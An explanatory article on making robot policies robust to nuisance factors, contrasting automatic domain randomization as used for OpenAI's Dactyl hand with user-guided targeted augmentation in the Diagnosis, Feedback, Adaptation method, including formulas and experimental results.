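# Randomizing every nuisance factor versus varying only diagnosed ones in robot learning

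## Nuisance factors and two ways of making a robot robust to them

In robot learning, a robot acquires its behaviour from data or practice instead of hand-written rules. The result is a policy, a function that turns the robot's observations (usually camera images) into actions (usually motor commands). Learned policies often fail when something changes that should make no difference. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot trained at the factory on ceramic and metal mugs. When its new owner says "get my mug" and the mug is glass, the robot crashes.

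Such a policy is usually trained by behaviour cloning or reinforcement learning. In behaviour cloning, a person performs the task, often by steering the robot remotely. Each recording, called a demonstration, pairs the sensor readings at every moment with the person's action, and training adjusts the policy to reproduce those actions. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions, a reward function scores the outcomes, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This trial and error is slow and hard on hardware, so researchers mostly run it in simulation, where a physics engine computes how bodies move and a renderer produces the camera images. Simulators are always somewhat inaccurate. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, attribute this "reality gap" to omitted physical effects, badly estimated parameters and the solver's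 numerical shortcuts.

With either method, the training data determine the policy's behaviour only on inputs similar to those they contain. If every mug in the data is opaque, the data don't determine what the network will output for a transparent one. Researchers call the mismatch between training and use distribution shift. A nuisance factor is any property of the scene, sensors or robot that can differ between training and use but is not the goal of the task. Examples include the mug's material, the colour of the table and the friction of the gripper pads.

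Large pretrained models can still fail when nuisance factors change. In *Augmentron*, Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5, a model that maps images and a language instruction to robot actions, on 1,793 real demonstrations of placing a cup on a saucer, folding a towel and putting a flower in a vase. The model succeeded in 66.7% of trials in the original setting, 50.7% when a steel work surface replaced the wooden one, and 18.0% when a few irrelevant objects were added to the scene. Each figure pools 150 physical trials, but from only one training run per task.

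Designers use two methods to try to make robots robust to nuisance factors. Broad randomization varies every factor the designers can vary, without first identifying which ones cause failures. The best-known example is OpenAI's Dactyl, a five-fingered robot hand trained entirely in simulation (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al., 2019, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*). The researchers varied friction, gravity, object geometry, motor backlash, sensor noise, lighting, camera angle and surface textures, and an algorithm called automatic domain randomization (ADR) widened the ranges as performance improved. Targeted augmentation creates extra training examples by varying only selected features, which can be chosen by measurement or by a person. In Peng and colleagues' method, the robot's user flags a feature as irrelevant to the task, and the new examples vary only that feature.

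### The randomization objective

Domain randomization is the general name for training across many simulated environments whose parameters come from random draws. Write $\xi$ for the parameters that fix one environment and $p(\xi)$ for the distribution the designers draw them from. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, state the objective for a policy $f$ that learns from labelled examples:

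$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid \xi)}\; \ell\big(f(x),\, y\big)\Big]$$

In the formula, the outer average is over environments $\xi$, and each observation $x$ is rendered inside one of them. The loss $\ell$ grows with the error between the policy's output $f(x)$ and the correct action $y$, and training minimizes the average loss over all sampled environments and observations. Reinforcement learning has no $y$, so training instead maximizes the policy's expected reward, also averaged over $\xi$. Muratore and colleagues identify the outer average as the key difference from the ordinary problem.

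If material is the only parameter in the mug example, factory training gives ceramic and metal a probability of one half each and glass a probability of zero, so an error on glass adds nothing to the average and training does not correct it. If each material gets one third, an error on glass counts as much as an error on ceramic. Jin and colleagues describe the aim as coverage, meaning that $p(\xi)$ should be wide enough to include real scenes as special cases, though the simulated scenes need not look real. Because the objective is still an average, a policy can score well on it while failing on some rare scenes in the distribution.

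Muratore and colleagues trace domain randomization to Jakobi and co-workers, who in 1995 added random noise to simulated sensors and actuators. In visual robot learning, the usual starting point is *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* by Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), although they credit Sadeghi and Levine with having already flown a real quadrotor using a policy trained in varied simulated scenes. Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate a geometric object on a table from a single camera image. They gave every surface in every training image a random flat colour, gradient or checker pattern, varied the positions of the lights and camera, and added up to ten distractor objects. On real photographs the detector was accurate to about 1.5 cm, and a robot that passed its estimates to standard motion-planning software picked up the target in 38 of 40 cluttered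 trials. The network was a detector and not a full policy (its label $y$ was a position), but the method carried over to policies.

### Which factors to vary, and how widely

To choose $p(\xi)$, designers must decide which parameters to randomize and what range to give each one, as *Active Domain Randomization* (2019) describes. These decisions are easy to confuse, and "broad" randomization might mean many parameters or wide ranges. Tobin and colleagues let colours take any value, but moved the camera only within a 10 × 5 × 10 cm box and did not randomize table height, because it was hard to estimate from one uncalibrated camera.

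Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, randomized the same parameters throughout (link masses, damping and gravity) and changed only their distributions. They trained two simulated walking robots in one physics engine and tested them in another, which stood in for the real world. Searching over each parameter's mean and variance raised performance in the second engine by an average of 102% for one robot and 80% for the other, compared with a default setting. The choice of distribution can therefore substantially affect performance even when the list of parameters is fixed, but the gain cannot be attributed to the width of the distributions alone because the search also changed their means.

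*AffordSim* (2026) tests separately which factors to vary and how widely to vary them, using a real robot that has to put a banana on a plate. In the first test, π0.5 succeeded in 50% of trials when training varied background, object position and lighting, but in only 10% when position was not varied. The second test varied only background and position, and widened the window of positions from 10 to 20 to 30 cm. Success went from 30% to 50% to 40%, but each setting had only ten trials, so the final drop is a difference of one trial. The effect on the amount of data needed was clearer, since covering the window equally densely took 300 demonstrations at 10 cm and 2,700 at 30 cm.

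ADR sets the width of each factor's range automatically, but people still list the factors to randomize. A user's flag determines what goes on that list. The terminology can blur this distinction. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends randomizing "targetedly", but it uses the word to mean choosing plausible ranges around whatever the engineers remain unsure of, which also concerns width.

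### Changes that keep the old action and changes that do not

Repainting the wall changes what the robot observes but not the correct action. This is called an action-preserving change, and the recorded action can be reused as the training label. Raising the table by ten centimetres is not action-preserving, because the old motion would drive the gripper into the table.

In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) call a change "visual" if it alters the images at the start of the task and "behavioral" if an expert would have to act differently. Some changes are both.

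| Change | Alters the image | Alters the correct action |
|---|---|---|
| Colour or texture of a surface, colour of an object, lighting | Yes | No |
| Mass, friction or fragility of an object | No | Yes |
| Table height, position or shape of an object | Yes | Yes |

The first row covers the case where training on randomized data teaches a network to ignore a factor. In *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization*, Rabinovitz, Grupen and Tamar (2021) split an observation into relevant properties $x$, such as an object's pose, and irrelevant properties $e$, such as its texture. If the label $y$ is independent of $e$, minimizing the average loss pushes the network towards predictions that ignore $e$. They prove that an optimal solution discards $e$ if the network processes $x$ and $e$ separately, an assumption they call idealistic. If $y$ depends on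 $e$, the argument does not justify keeping the old label after $e$ changes.

Augmentron falls under the first row. It masks the robot and the task objects in each recorded frame, replaces the surroundings or the work surface with generated imagery, and keeps the recorded actions and their timing. When Tandon and colleagues replaced half of their real data with an equal amount of these edited recordings, the success rate among unfamiliar objects rose from 18.0% to 45.3%.

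*Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) points out that data augmentation can only change an observation after the camera or renderer has produced it, while domain randomization can change the simulator itself. Editing images therefore cannot vary physical properties such as the weight of a mug.

A change that alters both the image and the action is riskier, because the edited image can look right while its action label is wrong. In *MobileVISTA*, Wistreich, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied robots whose movable bases stop a few centimetres from where the demonstrations took place. This shift changes both the camera's view and the reach the arm needs. Changing only the images or only the actions gave worse policies than changing both together.

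When a variation changes the correct actions, a recorded demonstration needs new ones. Wistreich and colleagues compute them by applying the reverse of the base's displacement to each recorded hand position, then solving for joint angles that put the hand there. *Novel Demonstration Generation with Gaussian Splatting Enables Robust One-Shot Manipulation* (2025) handles a moved object by moving the gripper's key poses along with it and using a motion planner to fill in the path between them. Varying a mug's shape also requires new actions, and *RoboRecast* (2026) adapts demonstrations of putting a mug in a drawer to mugs from a pool of twelve models. Reinforcement learning in simulation needs no action labels. Akkaya and colleagues didn't need to know the right finger movements for an unusually slippery cube, because they trained the policy with one in simulation and used a reward function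 to score its attempts.

In practice, broad randomization mixes all these kinds of change. *SimVLA* (2026) draws object colour from the whole colour range, object mass from 0.1 to 0.5 kg and cabinet height from a normal distribution around 0.85 m, and also varies the camera and lighting. The different kinds can still need different handling. In one experiment, Jin and colleagues let backgrounds, lights and camera position change at every step of a run, but kept table height and distractor positions fixed within each run, because changing those midway could make the task impossible to finish as planned.

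The two strategies are therefore interchangeable only for some nuisance factors. Either one works for wall colour, and the choice depends on the resources each needs and how well each covers the colours that turn up. With friction, the grip has to change with how slippery a mug is, even if the owner has no preference about slipperiness. Flagging friction and reusing the recorded actions cannot produce the new grip. Broad randomization can, if it includes a simulator that models friction and a training method that finds new actions. Broad image edits that keep the recorded actions cannot produce it either.

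### One mug, two owners

Suppose the first owner wants any mug. Peng and colleagues propose to "recycle" the actions for ceramic mugs as labels for the glass one, provided it has a similar size and shape. That may not be enough, because glass can be more slippery or more fragile than ceramic, and Gao and colleagues list friction and fragility among the hidden properties that change what an expert does. The owner can confirm that a glass mug is wanted, but whether the ceramic grip will hold it depends on the mug's physical properties.

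The second owner considers the glass object a cup, so does not want it when asking for a mug. The pixels and physics are the same as in the first house, but the robot should now leave the glass object alone. In Rabinovitz and colleagues' notation, material has moved from $e$ to $x$. Whether a feature is relevant to the task depends on what the particular user wants, which Peng and colleagues argue designers cannot know in advance. They distinguish a shift in the scene from a shift in the reward, which is a difference between the goal the policy learned and the goal its user has in mind.

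Widening the ranges does not help the second owner. Domain randomization can alter nearly any part of the training problem, but *Active Domain Randomization* notes that it holds the reward constant. If the factory's reward counts every mug-shaped object as a mug, training on more materials makes the robot fetch glass more reliably in both houses. Training built a similar preference into Tobin and colleagues' detector. Because colours were random in training, the detector could use only an object's size and shape. This worked well for finding a cube in clutter, but the detector could not tell a red cube from a blue one of the same size.

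## How automatic domain randomization widens every range

In 2018 OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a block to any requested orientation. Researchers tuned the randomization ranges manually, which took months of training a policy, trying it on the real hand and adjusting the simulator. A year later, Akkaya and colleagues introduced automatic domain randomization (ADR), which replaces that tuning with a rule that needs no trials on the real robot. The rule widens a range when the policy performs well at its edge and narrows it when the policy performs badly there.

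### Testing the edges

Training starts in a single simulated environment whose parameters match measurements of the physical hand, so every range has zero width at first. From then on, ADR alternates at random between two kinds of episode. In half of them it draws every parameter from its current range, and the policy practises in the resulting environment. The other half test an edge:

1. ADR picks one parameter at random and flips a coin to choose the lower or upper end of its range.
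2. It fixes the parameter at that end, draws all the others from their ranges and runs the policy.
3. It adds the policy's score to a list that belongs to that end alone. For the hand, the score is the number of goals reached before the episode ends.
4. When the list holds 240 scores, ADR averages them and empties the list. An average of 20 or more moves the end outward by 0.02, and an average of 10 or less moves it inward by 0.02. Anything between leaves it in place.

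The policy also trains on the edge episodes, so it sees extreme values more often than it would under uniform sampling. Akkaya and colleagues trained the vision network separately, using the same rule but a different score. Its score is the share of images on which all its estimates fall within a target error (5 mm for position, 5° for orientation). The ranges widen when this share is above 70% and narrow when it is below 30%.

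The steps of 0.02 are on an internal scale, which a formula converts to physical units. Cube size, for instance, is the default size multiplied by $e^{0.15\lambda}$, so $\lambda = 1$ gives a cube 16% larger. Widening one range from zero to 1.0 takes 50 outward moves, and therefore at least 12,000 edge episodes for that parameter alone. By the end of training, the block policy was practising with blocks 46 to 64 mm wide that weighed 23 to 179 g, under gravity of 6 to 14 m/s².

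ADR adjusts each factor separately, so the range of a parameter that makes the task hard stops widening while the others continue. But ADR measures only difficulty. If a parameter has no effect on the score, the average score at the edge of its range is the same as everywhere else, and the range keeps widening as long as the policy does well in general (up to a cap of 4.0). A wide final range can therefore mean either that the policy adapted to the factor or that the factor never affected the score.

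### Measuring the total width

Akkaya and colleagues summarize the breadth of training in one number, the ADR entropy. With $d$ parameters, where parameter $i$ ranges evenly from $\phi_i^L$ to $\phi_i^H$, it is the mean of the logarithms of the widths:

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \log\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right)$$

The entropy is measured in nats per dimension, where a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. For example, if the two parameters are friction, ranging from −0.50 to 0.50, and gravity, ranging from −0.10 to 0.10, the widths are 1.00 and 0.20. Their logarithms are 0 and −1.609, and the entropy is the average, −0.805.

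Suppose 240 episodes at gravity's upper end average 23 goals, so that end moves out to 0.12. Another 240 at friction's lower end average only 8 goals, so that end moves in to −0.48. Friction's range is now 0.98 wide and gravity's is 0.22. The logarithms of these widths are −0.020 and −1.514, and the entropy has risen to −0.767. Both ends moved by 0.02, but the entropy rose because the logarithm reflects proportional change, and gravity's range grew by 10% while friction's shrank by 2%.

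Raising $e$ to the entropy gives the geometric mean width, which is easier to picture. An entropy of 0.126 corresponds to a width of 1.13, and −0.348 to 0.71. Dividing by $d$ lets one compare runs with different numbers of parameters, but the entropy still depends on the scale chosen for each parameter, so values from two different systems are not directly comparable.

### What the Dactyl team randomized

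| Kind of factor | Examples |
|---|---|
| Simulated bodies | Size and mass of the cube, friction, gravity, joint damping, tendon stiffness, motor strength |
| Effects the simulator lacked | Delay between command and movement, motor backlash, noise on actions |
| Disturbances | Altered commands, and forces and torques on the cube |
| Policy's observations | Noise that stays fixed for an episode, noise redrawn at every step |
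| Camera images | Camera position and field of view; number, distance and brightness of lights; hue, gloss and metallic sheen of materials; contrast and grain |

The disturbances are meant to account for physical effects that nobody had modelled, so ADR could not vary them directly. At the start of each episode, a small neural network receives random weights. Its outputs mix with the policy's commands and push on the cube, and ADR sets how strongly. Akkaya and colleagues also tried the more usual approach of training an opponent to disrupt the policy, but the untrained networks gave better transfer between simulated environments, which they attribute to the greater diversity of random networks.

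The vision network estimates the cube's position and orientation from three camera images, and the policy receives that estimate instead of the images. Only the vision network is therefore trained to cope with changes in camera factors such as colour, and only the policy with changes in physical factors such as weight or friction.

### Turning a block on the real hand

In the block task, the hand must rotate a block to within 0.4 radians (about 23°) of a target orientation, and then a new target appears. A trial ends when the hand drops the block, runs out of time or reaches 50 targets. Akkaya and colleagues tested each policy in ten trials on the real hand and 500 in simulation.

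| Policy | Training time | Entropy | Mean successes, simulation | Mean successes, real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, original result | – | – | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| 2018 policy, run again | – | – | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| Manual randomization | 13.8 days | at most −0.348 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| ADR, early snapshot | 0.6 days | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| ADR, middle snapshot | 4.4 days | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
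| ADR, late snapshot | 13.8 days | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, long run | – | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| ADR, longest run | – | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fair comparison is between manual randomization and the late ADR snapshot. The two had the same training time, network and training settings, and differed only in the environments they practised in. ADR raised the mean from 2.7 to 13.3, with standard errors of 1.1 and 3.6. In simulation the two were almost level, so the simulated score gave no warning that one of them would fail on the real hand. (The simulated test used the manual ranges, which favoured the policy that had trained on them.)

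The other rows are harder to interpret. The three snapshots come from a single run, so the ranges widen as training continues, and the two long runs also used more computing power. The rise from 13.3 to 32.0 therefore cannot be credited to wider ranges alone.

Manual randomization used the 2018 settings, which already varied both physics and appearance, and nobody had chosen either policy's factors by diagnosing a failure. The experiment therefore compares two broad distributions, one fixed and one that grows to be wider, and does not test varying every factor against varying only those that caused trouble. Gradual growth accounts for part of the benefit, since policies trained from scratch on fixed wide ranges learned more slowly in simulation.

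The manual baseline was also out of date. When the team put the 2018 policy back on the hand, its mean fell from 18.8 successes to 4.0. They presume this happened because both the hardware and the simulation had changed since 2018. Among other changes, they had extended the rubber on the fingertips. The new manual policy reused the 2018 ranges without retuning them for the altered hand, so its 2.7 successes measure old ranges on new hardware. A few more months of tuning by hand might have produced a much better result, since the 2018 policy, when freshly tuned, had beaten the 13.3 of the matched ADR run. Hand-tuned ranges seem to work while they are current but go out of date quickly. Akkaya and colleagues report no similar re-run of an ADR policy, so it is unknown whether ADR policies hold up any better.

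### The Rubik's cube

Existing software, the Kociemba solver, computed the sequence of moves to solve the cube. The learned policy had to carry out each move, either by flipping the whole cube or by giving its top face a quarter turn. In most tests the cube was a modified Giiker cube, whose built-in sensors measured the angles of its six faces. Cameras supplied only the cube's position and orientation, and a motion-capture system tracked the fingertips.

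In each trial, the hand started with a solved cube and tried to apply a fixed competition scramble of 43 steps, which is as hard as undoing it. The best ADR policy averaged 26.8 steps over ten trials, completing at least half of the scramble in six trials and all of it in two. The policy with manual randomization averaged 1.8 steps and never got halfway.

The best policy had trained for months at larger scale, while the manual one had trained for about two weeks. The 60% and 20% success rates are therefore evidence of what ADR could achieve with very long training. In the matched comparison on this task, an ADR policy trained for the same two weeks averaged 3.8 steps against the manual policy's 1.8, and neither policy ever reached the halfway mark.

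The task became harder when the face angles also came from the cameras. The best policy then averaged 12.8 steps, got halfway in two trials and never finished. Even this version needed a corner cut out of each centre sticker, because a plain centre square looks the same after a quarter turn.

Making the simulator more accurate also helped, even with randomization. Akkaya and colleagues recalibrated the simulated hand's joints and tendons and tested the change on a simplified cube with two moving faces. A policy trained in the old simulation averaged 4.8 face turns, and one trained in the new simulation averaged 14.3.

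### Randomizing what the camera sees

The team also tested the vision network with randomization removed altogether. Its average orientation error was 3.95° on simulated images and 128.83° on real ones. A uniformly random guess at an orientation is wrong by 126.5° on average, so the network did no better than chance on real images. With randomization, the error rose to 6.52° on simulated images but fell to 7.81° on real ones.

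That randomized network used manual ranges. A network trained with ADR for a similar time reached 7.48° on real images, with a position error of 6.24 mm instead of 6.47 mm. On the simpler block, the error fell from 5.19° to 5.09°. For vision, then, choosing the ranges automatically added little to the benefit of randomizing appearance. The policy, which has to handle physics, gained much more from ADR.

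### How the policy's memory identifies the dynamics

The right grip depends on friction, so a policy must either use a compromise grip that works tolerably on both slippery and sticky cubes or estimate the friction of the cube it is holding. Dactyl's policy can estimate friction because it contains an LSTM, a network layer whose internal state carries over from one moment to the next. This state can record how the cube responded to earlier movements and so influence later ones. Akkaya and colleagues call this emergent meta-learning, meaning that the policy adapts during use although nobody programmed it to and its weights no longer change.

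Their first piece of evidence comes from 10,000 simulated trials of 50 cube flips each. The first flip takes about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settle at roughly 4 seconds. The researchers then interfered after the tenth and thirtieth flips:

- When they erased the LSTM's state, the next flips slowed down and then recovered.
- When they redrew the physical parameters and left the state alone, flips slowed in the same way and failures became more frequent than after an erasure. The state still held information about physics that no longer applied.
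- When they disabled a random joint, failures jumped and then declined over the following flips. Performance never quite caught up with that of trials in which the joint had been broken from the start.

The average speeds include only trials that reached all 50 flips. Otherwise the hardest environments would drop out early, and the average would improve even if the policy did not adapt. Part of the initial slowness also occurs because the cube is not yet well placed in the hand, which is why erasing the policy's state mid-trial slows the policy less than starting afresh.

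For the second piece of evidence, the team trained a small separate network to predict from the LSTM's state whether a physical parameter was above or below its average. At the start of an episode, the predictions were close to chance. Accuracy for cube size then rose above 80%, with most of the information arriving within five seconds. Accuracy for cube mass stayed between 50% and 60% in the Rubik's cube policy, which turns the cube slowly, so its mass matters less. Accuracy for cube size also rose with ADR entropy, from 68% for the early block snapshot to 83% for the long run, though those policies also differed in training time.

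A successful prediction shows that the state contains the information, but not that the policy uses it. The erasure test shows that the policy does use it, because flips slow down when the information is erased. These measurements all come from simulation. On the real hand, the researchers noticed that drops seemed more common early in a trial, which fits the same explanation, but they did not count the drops.

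### Maximizing entropy under a success constraint

ADR's edge tests use data inefficiently. Each one informs at most one end of one range, and an average between the thresholds changes nothing. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, proposed an alternative called DORAEMON, which states the goal of widening directly as an optimization problem:

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathcal{H}(p_\phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(\phi) \ge \alpha, \qquad D_{KL}\left(p_\phi \,\|\, p_{\text{old}}\right) \le \epsilon$$

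Here $p_\phi$ is the distribution of environments and $G(\phi)$ is the policy's probability of success in environments drawn from it. The first constraint keeps that probability above a chosen level $\alpha$. The second limits how far the distribution can move in one update, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

DORAEMON estimates $G$ for a proposed distribution by reweighting the episodes training has already produced, so it needs no special edge episodes. An episode counts double if its environment is twice as likely under the proposal as under the current distribution. The algorithm can therefore use every episode to adjust all the parameters at once. If success has dropped below $\alpha$, it moves to the nearby distribution with the highest estimated success before trying to widen again.

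Tiboni and colleagues illustrate the stopping point with a cart that must hold its position on a slope of unknown steepness. Beyond a certain angle, gravity pulls the cart harder than it can push, so no policy can succeed. A high $\alpha$ keeps the distribution mostly within the solvable angles, while a low $\alpha$ lets it extend to impossible slopes. In this example, the policy learned to handle every solvable angle with both settings. In their main experiments, they used $\alpha = 0.5$, accepting failure in up to half of the training episodes in exchange for greater variety.

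Tiboni and colleagues tested policies on a real robot that had to push a box with an unknown centre of mass to within 3 cm of a target. Randomized training varied 17 physical parameters. DORAEMON succeeded in 60% of 30 attempts, ADR in 26.67%, a policy trained without randomization in 13.33%, and policies trained on fixed wide ranges in none. The researchers attribute ADR's result to its ranges growing slowly and still being too narrow when training ended. The successful policies received a history of recent observations and actions. In one recorded run, a light touch revealed the shifted centre of mass, and the gripper moved over before pushing. This is a small real-world example of the adaptation measured in Dactyl's simulations.

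ADR and DORAEMON, in the form tested, are also limited because they treat each parameter independently. ADR's distribution is always a box, so if it includes heavy cubes and slippery cubes, it also includes cubes that are both, even if the policy can't handle that combination. *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (Curtis, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced GoFlow, which replaces the box with a normalizing flow, a neural network that can represent irregularly shaped distributions. The test task was to fit a gear onto a shaft when the gear sat off-centre in the gripper. Over ten real trials per method, GoFlow succeeded nine times, fixed wide ranges six times, ADR and DORAEMON five times each, and no randomization three times.

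With ten trials each, the order of the middle three means little, but the experiment does show that ADR doesn't always outperform fixed ranges. Fixed ranges may have done so much better here because this task had three randomized parameters, whereas the box-pushing task had 17. The design of the simulated tests also put ADR at a disadvantage. Curtis and colleagues chose ranges so wide that policies failed in most of the environments, and they started ADR in the middle of those ranges. The task may not be solvable there, and ADR cannot widen its ranges from a point where the policy always fails. OpenAI had avoided this problem by starting from measurements of the real hand.

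DORAEMON also does not always beat careful manual tuning. In *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it performed about as well as hand-tuned fixed ranges in controlling a laser.

### ADR in 2025 and 2026

ADR has become a standard option in robot-learning software. NVIDIA's widely used simulation framework, described in *Isaac Lab* (2025), includes it as a configurable curriculum with ready-made settings for dexterous hands. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also presents it as a way to turn randomization into a curriculum.

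Some researchers still use ADR in close to its original form. In *EigenDEXplore*, Gupta, Lum and colleagues (2026) trained a four-fingered Allegro hand to reorient a cube while ADR widened the ranges of sensor noise, action delay and physical properties, and they report breadth in nats per dimension, as OpenAI did. They were testing a new exploration method, which adds random finger movements coordinated in the way human fingers are, and they used ADR both with and without it. The policy trained with the new method progressed through the widening ranges sooner. When both policies faced the same level of randomization (−0.5), it averaged 12.3 consecutive successes, compared with 8.8 for the other policy. How wide ADR makes the ranges in a given amount of training thus depends on how fast the policy learns.

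Other papers use the name "automatic domain randomization" for a simpler procedure. In *LUCID* (2026), which trains dexterous skills from human videos, each simulated environment has a difficulty level from 0 to 10 that rises after a success and falls after a failure. The average level, rescaled to between 0 and 1, sets all the adaptive ranges together. At 0.5, each range is halfway between its starting value and a limit the designers fixed beforehand. *ADEPT* (2026) also moves its physical ranges towards preset limits as the success rate passes a threshold. *DexFormer* (2026) raises sensor noise and varies gravity as performance improves, and later tests the policy on real LEAP hands.

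The shared difficulty level in *LUCID* takes less compute than the 2019 algorithm because it needs no edge tests, but designers must again decide how wide each range should finally be. Because the success rate does not show which factor caused the failures, one difficult factor can also hold back all the others. With the 2019 algorithm's separate edges, a range that stops growing at least points to a factor that the policy handles poorly.

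Other recent systems use less performance feedback or none. *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the success rate only to decide when to start randomization, then expands the ranges by a fixed formula. *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) uses only the step count, raising gravity from zero to normal over the first 130,000 steps before adding random pushes. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses fixed ranges, chosen for broad coverage and not extensively tuned, with 920 recorded lighting conditions and 957 texture files for objects and fingertips. It reports that randomization significantly improved transfer to the real robot and leaves systematic range selection to future work.

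## How a person's flags restrict the augmentation

ADR widens a range according to the policy's score, which does not measure whether a particular owner cares about the factor. Peng and colleagues' method, Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation (DFA), gets this information from the owner after the robot has failed in the owner's home. It finds a feature of the scene whose change would have prevented the failure, then asks the owner whether that feature should matter.

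### From one failure to many examples

1. The policy runs in the new scene, and the user says whether it did what they wanted. DFA has to ask because it does not know the user's reward function.
2. If the run failed, the user demonstrates the task once in the same scene.
3. DFA edits the scene in many different ways and runs the policy in each edited version. It looks for the smallest edit that makes the policy's actions match the user's.
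4. The user watches the failed run next to the run in the edited scene, which is the counterfactual demonstration, and says whether the edited feature matters for the task.
5. If the user flags the feature as irrelevant, DFA copies the demonstration once for every value the feature can take. It edits the images and keeps the user's actions.
6. The policy trains further on the demonstration and its copies, by behaviour cloning.

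The counterfactual demonstration is included because people find it hard to tell why a learned policy failed. If the robot crashes into the coffee table while fetching a glass mug, the owner may well blame the table. A second run, in which the mug is ceramic and the robot succeeds, suggests that the mug's material caused the failure.

Some of the same researchers had earlier tried a different aid in *Fast Adaptation via Human Diagnosis of Task Distribution Shift* (Peng, Ho and colleagues, 2022). They trained policies with an attention mechanism and showed people a masked image of the parts of the scene the policy was using, to help them tell whether it had misidentified the goal or had not learned how to reach it. Participants distinguished these failures significantly better with the mask than from the robot's actions alone. The mask shows only which parts of the image the policy uses, whereas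 a counterfactual identifies a feature, such as colour, that an editor can then vary.

### The minimum edit

DFA searches over edits to a list of the objects in a scene and the "concepts" of each one, such as its colour and shape. Peng and colleagues write this list as $\Phi(s)$ for scene $s$. Changing an entry recolours or reshapes an object, and blanking an object's entries removes it. An image editor then turns the edited list back into an image.

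Let $s'_0$ be the opening scene of the failed run, $\Delta\phi$ an edit and $s_0^{\mathrm{cf}}$ the scene that results from it. The search solves

$$\underset{\Delta\phi}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \sum_{i,j} \mathbb{1}\Big[\Phi(s'_0)_i^j \neq \Phi(s_0^{\mathrm{cf}})_i^j\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \big|a_t^{\mathrm{cf}} - a_t^{h}\big| < \epsilon \;\text{ for every } t$$

The sum counts the features that differ between the two scenes, where $i$ indexes objects and $j$ indexes their concepts. In the constraint, $a_t^{\mathrm{cf}}$ is the policy's action at time $t$ in the edited scene, and $a_t^h$ is the user's action at that time in the demonstration. These actions must differ by at most $\epsilon$ at every step. Peng and colleagues measure the difference by summing the absolute differences in each component of the action.

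The constraint compares actions because DFA has no reward function to score the edited run. The search therefore finds a counterfactual only if the policy already behaves correctly in some scene close to the one where it failed.

The constraint also partly protects against edits that are not action-preserving. If the edited scene requires a different motion, a competent policy will produce it, its actions will not match the demonstration, and the search will reject the edit. However, this check covers only the value the search found. If the owner flags the mug's shape after one successful edit, DFA attaches the same actions to every other shape on the list without testing them.

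### A yellow goal

In 2D navigation, the simplest domain that Peng and colleagues use, an agent starts in the top left corner of a 36 × 36 pixel image and must reach a coloured goal in the bottom right corner within 20 steps. Each action is a horizontal and a vertical displacement. Suppose all ten training demonstrations showed a red goal, but the goal is now yellow and the agent wanders off. The user therefore demonstrates the route, moving about 1.6 pixels right and 1.6 pixels down at each step.

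DFA then recolours the goal and runs the policy again. With a green goal, the policy might begin by moving 0.2 right and 1.5 down. This differs from the user's action by 1.4 + 0.1 = 1.5. With a red goal it might move 1.5 right and 1.7 down, a difference of only 0.2. If the tolerance is 0.3 and the later steps match equally well, the search returns "make the goal red", an edit that changes one feature. (The displacements and the tolerance are illustrative.)

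The user now sees the agent fail with a yellow goal and succeed with a red one, and tells DFA whether the goal's colour matters. A user who wants the agent to go to any goal says it doesn't. DFA then pairs the actions from the single demonstration with goals of every colour in this domain (red, green, blue and yellow) and fine-tunes the policy on the result, so the user doesn't have to demonstrate each colour.

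A user who specifically wants the agent to go to the yellow goal says that colour matters. DFA then makes no copies, and the policy trains on the single demonstration. This user is like the owner who considers the glass object a cup. DFA can distinguish users who care about colour from those who don't only by asking them.

If the goal has instead moved to the bottom left corner, no recolouring will make the policy follow the user's new route. The search fails, so DFA does not request a flag and again trains only on the demonstration. This is right because copying the old actions to a goal in a new place would teach the wrong route.

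### What the search has to know in advance

DFA needs a list of the concepts that might change, but not the values that will turn up in the user's home or the values that appeared in training. Peng and colleagues allow the list to be incomplete, but if a reflection on the floor causes the failure and reflections are not on the list, DFA cannot propose them. Broad randomization also depends on such a list, but with DFA the user decides, after a failure, which entry to vary.

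The augmentation also needs an editor that can change one concept without altering the rest of the image. A simulator can do this exactly because it stores every object's colour and shape. In a real kitchen, the editor would have to be a generative image model. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that a usable list of objects and concepts may be hard to obtain in cluttered scenes.

The search is exhaustive. It has privileged access to the order of the objects in the list and tries all their possible values. As a shortcut, it first checks whether an object's presence affects the policy at all. Peng and colleagues say that this may not be practical outside their experiments, because the number of possible edits grows quickly with the number of objects and concepts. They suggest learning from earlier tasks which edits to try first, or replacing the search with gradient descent. *Adaptive Language-Guided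 Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) later addressed the related problem of finding which features are relevant when learning a reward function from demonstrations.

Flags are also coarse. A user can restrict the robot to one value of a concept or accept all of them, but cannot accept some and exclude others. If the owner of the glass mug would accept any material except paper, DFA could not record that preference.

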